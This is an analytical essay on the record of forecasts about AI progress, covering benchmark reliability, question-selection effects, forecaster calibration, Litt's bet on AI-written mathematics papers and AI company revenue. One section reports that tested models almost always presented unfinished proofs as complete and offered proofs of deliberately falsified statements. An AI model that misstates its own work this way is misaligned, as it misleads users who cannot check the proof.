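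This happens because the errors are concentrated in a few families. Suppose a model never makes a mistake in 85% of the families and is right 80% of the time in the others. Its accuracy on a single try is 97%, and it gets all 16 answers right in 85.4% of the families. That is very close to the actual result.

*EarthRecord* (2026) checks this directly on a different kind of task, questions about satellite images. Claude Opus 5.5 answered each of 226 questions three times. It was right every time on 193, wrong every time on 20, and inconsistent on only 13. Its overall accuracy was 88.8%. If each answer had independently had that chance of being right, the model would have got about 158 questions right every time and probably none wrong every time.

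Repeated attempts aren't independent, because the same model sees the same question and only some random choices in writing the answer differ. If it misreads a picture once, it will probably misread it again. A 97% system is therefore more dependable on most questions than the simple calculation suggests, but asking again often doesn't help with the others. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can still fail most jobs that have many steps. If errors were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would fail most jobs of 23 or more steps. If errors are concentrated, a long job may go smoothly when it avoids the model's weak spots and fail nearly every time when it doesn't.

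The scores don't measure how often models fail on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues deliberately left out questions that the models always got right. In May and June 2026 they tried each candidate question four times on each of five models. They kept a question only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong and reviewers agreed that a failure would look absurd. A random sample of equally simple questions would almost certainly have produced higher scores.

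This filter doesn't guarantee that the questions are consistently hard for models. If each of the 20 answers had an independent 99% chance of being right, a question would still have an 18% chance of being selected. The test therefore probably includes some questions that models missed by chance along with those that expose real weaknesses, which helps explain how the best models can get 97% of the answers right on questions chosen because some model had failed them.

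The filter also affects comparisons over time. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the test over the previous six months. Some of this progress was to be expected, because choosing questions that the spring models got wrong lowers their scores more than it lowers the scores of later models with different weaknesses. In August 2025, MathArena similarly collected 12 contest problems that none of the models it tried could solve. By May 2026, the best score on them was 80%.

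People made mistakes on Kelly and colleagues' questions too. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, even though the researchers kept an original question only if at least three of four raters got it right. The best models were more accurate on a single attempt than the average rater. It would be more natural to assume that the raters were careless or in a hurry than that they couldn't count or read. Critics of AI rarely consider an equally mild explanation for a model's mistake.

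### Failures that should change a forecast

Failures concentrated in one skill are much more informative than the same number spread over many. Suppose the system that answered 95 of 101 questions correctly had failed six of ten spatial reasoning questions and no others. With a uniform prior for each group, its estimated accuracy would be 42% on spatial questions and 99% on the rest, compared with 93.2% overall. This discovery should raise a forecast for an algebra exam and lower one for an exam with many diagrams.

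In *Humanity's First Exam*, errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, mostly because models misjudged positions and directions or miscounted objects. This is partly because 316 of the 544 questions (58%) include a picture, but a question with a picture still produced about twice as many errors on average as one without. Longer reasoning helped far less with pictures than with text, which suggests that many errors happen when the model reads the picture and can't be corrected by further reasoning.

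Contest mathematics shows the same weakness. Kangaroo is a multiple-choice contest for middle-school students in which many problems depend on a picture. In the MathArena tests, GPT-5.5 scored 94.9% on a set of these problems and 97% on two much harder, text-only contests for older students. A student who scored 97% on the harder contests would probably find Kangaroo trivial.

A weakness that survives several generations of models deserves more weight than one that has appeared only once, because developers have had time to fix it. The spatial errors that Davis found in both GPT-4 and o1-preview were a reasonable basis for caution in 2024, but they are a weaker one now. In *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than people in every category of questions about real images, although people still beat all the standard models on simulated scenes. The comparison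 is rough because the people and the models answered different selections of questions.

People's errors on that test were concentrated too. When a movement changed which object was nearer, people answered only 54% of the questions correctly, and every wrong answer was the one that had been right before the movement. They seem to have systematically failed to update a mental picture, but it would be odd to infer that people don't understand depth.

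Failures that users can't detect matter most to anyone who wants to rely on a system. Anyone can check a count of mugs, but a student who needs help with a proof may not be able to find the gap in it. Human contestants usually know when they haven't solved a problem, but the models that Petrov and colleagues tested almost always presented their solutions as complete. The only notable exceptions were two attempts in which o3 wrote that it couldn't produce a rigorous solution.

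Better proof-writing didn't automatically fix this problem. MathArena's researchers took results from recent mathematics papers, changed them to make them false, and asked models to prove them. A model passed if it answered that the statement was false or that it couldn't find a proof. The table shows results published in May 2026.

| Model | US Olympiad 2026 | False statements not "proved" |
|---|---|---|
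| GPT-5.5 | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 4.5% |

GPT-5.4 could prove nearly everything on an olympiad paper, but it also offered proofs of more than 60% of the false statements it was given. Someone who forecast its olympiad score correctly could still have been far too optimistic about how safely a student could use it. These failures are seldom visible, because a convincing proof of a false statement doesn't look absurd in a screenshot.

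## What a forecasting error shows

One wrong forecast is weak evidence about a forecaster's ability. But nearly all the biggest errors in forecasts about MATH, MMLU and FrontierMath were underestimates of AI performance. At least five explanations are plausible, and each would produce a different pattern in the results.

| If this were the main cause | We would expect |
|---|---|
| Forecasters made little effort or had poor tools | Better pay and tools to remove most of the error |
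| Their intervals were too narrow | Results outside the intervals on both sides |
| One unforeseen method moved many scores | Large errors on several tests at once, then smaller ones |
| Progress sped up in 2024 | Small errors before then, and later errors that grow with the length of the forecast |
| Laboratories trained towards the tests | Fast progress on the tests they care about, slower progress elsewhere |

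### Why results beat forecasts

Low effort by the forecasters explains little of the error on the MATH benchmark. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety well and let its members enter any distribution they liked, but their forecast was still far too low.

Prize money didn't guarantee accuracy on Metaculus either. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed 69 of the 111 questions in a tournament that the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. The crowd's average logarithmic score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site. On Metaculus' version of this score, higher is better, and treating every value in the allowed range as equally likely earns zero. Forecasts were no more accurate on questions with more forecasters. An earlier series of AI questions, answered by top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts, averaged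 1.77 on its 11 numerical questions. The choice of forecasters may therefore matter more than the money, although the two series had different questions.

The tournament's forecast intervals were too narrow. When a forecast was too optimistic, the result fell below the forecast's 10th percentile more than half the time. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, only a fifth of the results below the median would have been that low. Overconfidence explains why so many results surprised people, but not why the results on MATH and MMLU were above the intervals rather than below them.

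Unforeseen methods explain the direction of the errors, at least in 2022 and 2023. Minerva accounted for most of the first error on MATH, and the forecasts people made after seeing it were much closer. But Prieto found no obvious common cause behind the biggest surprises in the Metaculus tournament, and none of them seemed to come from a paper that appeared just before the deadline.

A faster trend can't explain the errors of 2022, but it fits the later ones well. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one index of capability. Since September 2024 the top score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 that September. A forecast of 6 points a year from there would have reached about 147 by June 2026, and a forecast using the midpoint of the two rates would have reached 154. The best model that month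 scored 162.5. Taking the midpoint, as Todd often did, therefore put a forecast about seven months behind after less than two years.

The date and size of the change are less certain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimated a 90% acceleration starting in April 2024, and cited a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons starting that October. Epoch AI later found that two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, gave the best fit on three measures. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. The new method probably caused the faster trend, so the two explanations are compatible.

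Training towards the tests is harder to assess, because it could mean two things. A laboratory might tune a model to one benchmark, or train it on mathematics and programming in general, where a computer can easily check the answers. General training can explain success on an unseen Putnam paper or on previously unsolved problems, but tuning to a benchmark can't. General training also fits the steady trend on WeirdML, a programming test with unusually tight limits that laboratories have not focused on. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

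Forecasters can also allow for such training in advance. Anthropic often lists SWE-bench Verified first when it announces a model, and some people's job is to raise scores on it. AI Digest's respondents knew that labs were working hard on this test, and their median forecast was too high.

The best account combines several of these explanations. New training methods worked especially well in subjects with checkable answers, producing sudden jumps in performance and then faster improvement. Forecasters' intervals were too narrow to allow for either.

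### Do experts always underestimate AI?

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) claims that AI capabilities "have consistently surprised experts for over a decade". It cites Steinhardt's forecasts for 2023 as one example, saying that forecasters underestimated progress again. The forecasters did underestimate progress on MMLU, and the Hypermind crowd also underestimated it on MATH, but Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd overestimated progress on MATH.

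Progress on altered images in 2022 was also slower than the Hypermind crowd expected, although the result was inside its 90% interval. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high by 0.55 logits, about as large as the error in the other direction on OSWorld, where people predicted 60% and the best score was 72.6%. Among the survey's other benchmarks, the median was far too low for Cybench and almost exactly right for FrontierMath and RE-Bench. Epoch AI doesn't think the overshoot on SWE-bench Verified should change the views of forecasters as a whole very much. By the same standard, the error on OSWorld shouldn't either.

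The Metaculus tournament is a better check because it covered more than benchmarks. Prieto found where each result fell in the crowd's forecast distribution. If the crowd is well calibrated, the results should be spread evenly across its percentiles, and over all 69 questions they roughly were. But this balance came from errors that cancelled out. The crowd underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of new research papers. It also slightly overestimated economic measures such as the market value of technology companies, though this could easily be due to chance.

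Prieto raises, but doubts, the possibility that AI improves surprisingly fast on tests while the rest of the world reacts slowly. Some of the computing questions were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and a few of the fastest don't have the graphics chips that AI training uses. The number of papers in a six-month period may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field. Most of the questions also closed before, or very soon after, ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared.

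In the forecasts on record, people have underestimated benchmark scores more often than they have overestimated them, especially in mathematics. This pattern is too narrow to justify adding a few points to every forecast about AI.

### Todd's comparison

In October 2026, Todd compared how well several groups had predicted AI progress over the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd says he underestimated it too.

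His evidence goes well beyond mathematics. Most forecasters on the LEAP panel expected that by the end of 2026 AI would have an 80% chance of completing software tasks that take people three hours. AI reached that level in April. Todd had predicted six hours, which looked about right in October. Most of the panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

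Events have moved at 70% to 90% of the speed described in *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers considered extreme when it came out. This makes it one of the more accurate forecasts in the comparison, even though it was meant to describe the most likely course of events, not the median.

Todd made some of his predictions informally, in a March 2025 article about what would follow if the trend continued. He judges that about three were on track and three or four were too slow. They had no stated probabilities or resolution rules, so another reader could count them differently. He also made five formal forecasts, and he counts three as within his intervals and the other two, on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, as much too slow. But two of those three were for the end of 2026, which was still more than two months away when he scored them.

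Todd graded his own work, though not generously. The choice of questions is a more serious limitation. He looked at a few measures over one period of fast progress, and in such a period the most optimistic group will usually look best, whether or not it understood why progress would be fast.

His verdict on company leaders has another weakness. He worked out his correction, which turns "six months" into "six to 18 months", after seeing the results, and its range covers a threefold difference in speed. He names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few who predicted the progress in mathematics. When thousands of people make public predictions, a few will be right about almost anything, so Schmidt's success is little evidence of skill unless we also count his other predictions.

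Todd says that he corrected his main mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved afterwards. This is plausible, but most of those later forecasts are less than a year old, so any errors in them may not have shown yet.

### Shift, widen or change forecasters

A forecaster whose last forecast was too low can raise the next one, by an amount that depends on how much of the error will recur. Suppose that forecasters' lasting biases have a standard deviation of b, and that luck on a single question has a standard deviation of s. After n independent errors with an average of e, the best correction is e × nb²/(nb² + s²). If b and s are equal, the forecaster should correct for half of a single error, or for 80% of the average of four. The correction should be smaller if the four errors share a cause.

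The Hypermind forecasts show how badly a mechanical correction can work. The table lists the crowd's second set of forecasts, each raised by half or all of the crowd's first error on the same test, measured in logits.

| Forecast for June 2023 | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd's actual forecast | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Raised by half of the 2022 error | 82% | 77% |
| Raised by all of the 2022 error | 93% | 80% |
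| Result | 69.6% | 86.4% |

On MMLU, either correction would have helped. On MATH, even half the correction would have made the forecast much worse, because most of the 2022 error came from a single jump that didn't happen again. So people need some idea of why the last forecast was wrong before they shift the next one. A faster trend is a much better reason to shift than a one-off jump, because the trend affects every later year, while the new starting score already includes the jump.

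When the cause is unclear, it makes more sense to widen the interval. Under the logarithmic rule, this adds a little to the penalty when the result is near the median and can reduce it much more when the result is far away. If someone with a bell-shaped distribution doubles its standard deviation, the penalty rises by 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) when the result is exactly at the median and falls by 2.7 when the result is three of the original standard deviations away. The change lowers the penalty whenever the result is more than about 1.4 of the original standard deviations from the median. For someone whose intervals were already the right width, it raises the penalty by an average of about 0.3 per question.

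Widening the range also makes a forecast less useful. A forecast that next year's score will be between 20% and 95% may be well calibrated, but it won't help a department decide whether to change its exams.

A third response is to rely on different forecasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on events six to 24 months away, with separate records for machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. It reports that the researchers' calibration had improved by the second year of Steinhardt's experiment, while superforecasters still underestimated progress. But the second-year forecasts that did well were mainly Steinhardt's own and the Metaculus crowd's, so this is weak evidence about researchers in general. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* had already pointed out in 2017 that many of the milestones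 in its survey would fall within a decade and could show how reliable individual experts were.

A good short-term record may not help us choose whom to believe about the distant future. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant link between participants' accuracy on the settled questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100. The results therefore don't support a claim that the better forecasters were either more or less worried than the others. Forecasting skill may still be useful over long periods, because participants may have differed too little in accuracy for a link to show.

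Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, particularly about AI. Four months of discussion barely changed either group's views. Yet the superforecasters raised their forecasts for MATH a great deal during the same tournament. People seem to have been much more willing to change their minds about next year's score, where they had a new result to look at.

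More evidence will come in 2030, when more of the tournament's questions close. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The answer will hardly separate the two groups' accuracy unless it is "yes", which would strongly favour the experts.

Forecasters can now also use AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a system called Cassi that breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. Parity with superforecasters is impressive on general questions but less reassuring for predicting AI, where superforecasters have done worse than experts. Universities would most want to ask conditional questions, such as how one policy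 would change the chance of some later event, but AI systems did significantly worse on these about a year ago, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

### From exams to research

In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, made a bet about whether AI could do research. Besiroglu (2025), who took the other side, sets out the terms in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*. An AI system would have until March 2030 to produce number theory papers as good as those that *Annals of Mathematics*, a top mathematics journal, was publishing in 2025. It would have to work without detailed mathematical guidance and spend no more than $100,000 on computing per paper. Litt would judge whether the papers met the standard.

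Litt stood to win $250 or lose $750. The bet was fair if AI had a 25% chance of succeeding, so he presumably thought the chance was lower. He thought it quite likely that AI would be involved in such a paper by 2030, but not that it would write one alone. By February 2026 he expected to lose, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). He conceded in August, a few days after OpenAI announced that its Astra model had solved ten open problems.

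The concession is weaker evidence than a settled bet because, as Litt says in Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, no AI system had yet met the terms, though he expected one to do so very soon. Still, he is a specialist in the relevant field, had money at stake and would have been the judge, so he had good reason to wait if he saw a good chance of winning.

Litt's explanation of his mistake is more useful than the result. In early 2025 the models had enormous mathematical knowledge, and a person with that knowledge would almost certainly have been doing very good research. The models weren't, so Litt concluded that they lacked other abilities. He was right, but some of those abilities were easier to acquire than he expected, and others were unnecessary because the models' strengths made up for them.

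Todd's expectation of a large gap between exam-style problems and new ideas had a similar weakness. In May 2026, only five months after AxiomProver's Putnam results, an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture about distances between points. In Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman recalls people saying that AI could talk but never do mathematics, then that it could do contest mathematics but never research.

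A system that can do some research can't necessarily do all of it. Litt had imagined that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any other. He now says this is definitely not true, because the models' best work covers only a small part of what mathematicians do. Several mathematicians told Understanding AI that they still expected AI to be poor at building theories, which means inventing new definitions and frameworks. Tsimerman doubts that this limit will last either. His argument from past failures is reasonable, but it rests on a few cases and gives no date.

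With research results, as with exam results, it also matters who did what. *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026) describes how 30 mathematicians met at Harvard in June 2026 to mark AI answers to ten difficult problems. Seven of the problems got a passing answer from at least one of four AI systems, so each system may have passed fewer on its own.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 150-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof checkers. This is number theory well above the standard of Litt's bet, but it's unclear whether it would have met the terms,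 because Alpöge guided the early work and says that Claude pulled far ahead only near the end. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as noting that forecasters still expected a proof in 2035 a week before the announcement.

### Scores and practical effects

Many people accept that forecasts of rapid AI progress were right and ask why so little else has changed. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania separates the prediction that AI would improve very fast, which came true, from the prediction that it would transform the world. He still sees no large effect on growth, jobs or daily life.

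The AI Digest survey partly supports this view. Its respondents predicted benchmark results well, but they expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and only about 0.6% did. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters had less good data for extrapolating practical effects. It also quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks that models are becoming more impressive at the rate optimists predict but more useful at the slower rate sceptics predict.

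Revenue doesn't fit that pattern. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The error probably didn't come from respondents confusing annualised revenue, which is the current rate of sales multiplied up to a year, with the total for 2025. Of the 33 who explained their forecasts, nine clearly used the annualised figure and only two the total. Forecasts for 2026 were also too low. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of the year, and the companies reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* forecast only $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

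Customers don't usually pay a hundred billion dollars a year for something useless, so AI companies' revenue is good evidence that AI has become more useful. It is weaker evidence that AI has transformed the economy, because that sum is only about a third of 1% of the American economy. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now, so people could badly underestimate AI companies' sales and still be right about the economy as a whole.

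Forecasts of AI's risks had mixed success. AI Digest asked respondents for the probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings during 2025. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. Many respondents doubted that AI could meaningfully help people with little training create a chemical, biological or nuclear threat. OpenAI raised all three ratings, which gives the median forecasts an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for forecasting 50% each time.

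Some of the disagreement about usefulness comes from how people measure it. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts based on METR's time horizons with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. The tasks that AI completes reliably at work are much shorter than the forecasts imply, and the gap at OpenAI grew between June and October 2026. Naam blames the tests more than the forecasters, because a benchmark has to use tasks that a computer can clearly mark as passed or failed, and real work is messier. Todd's finding that AI beat most forecasts of its time horizon is compatible with this, since he checked those forecasts against the benchmark.
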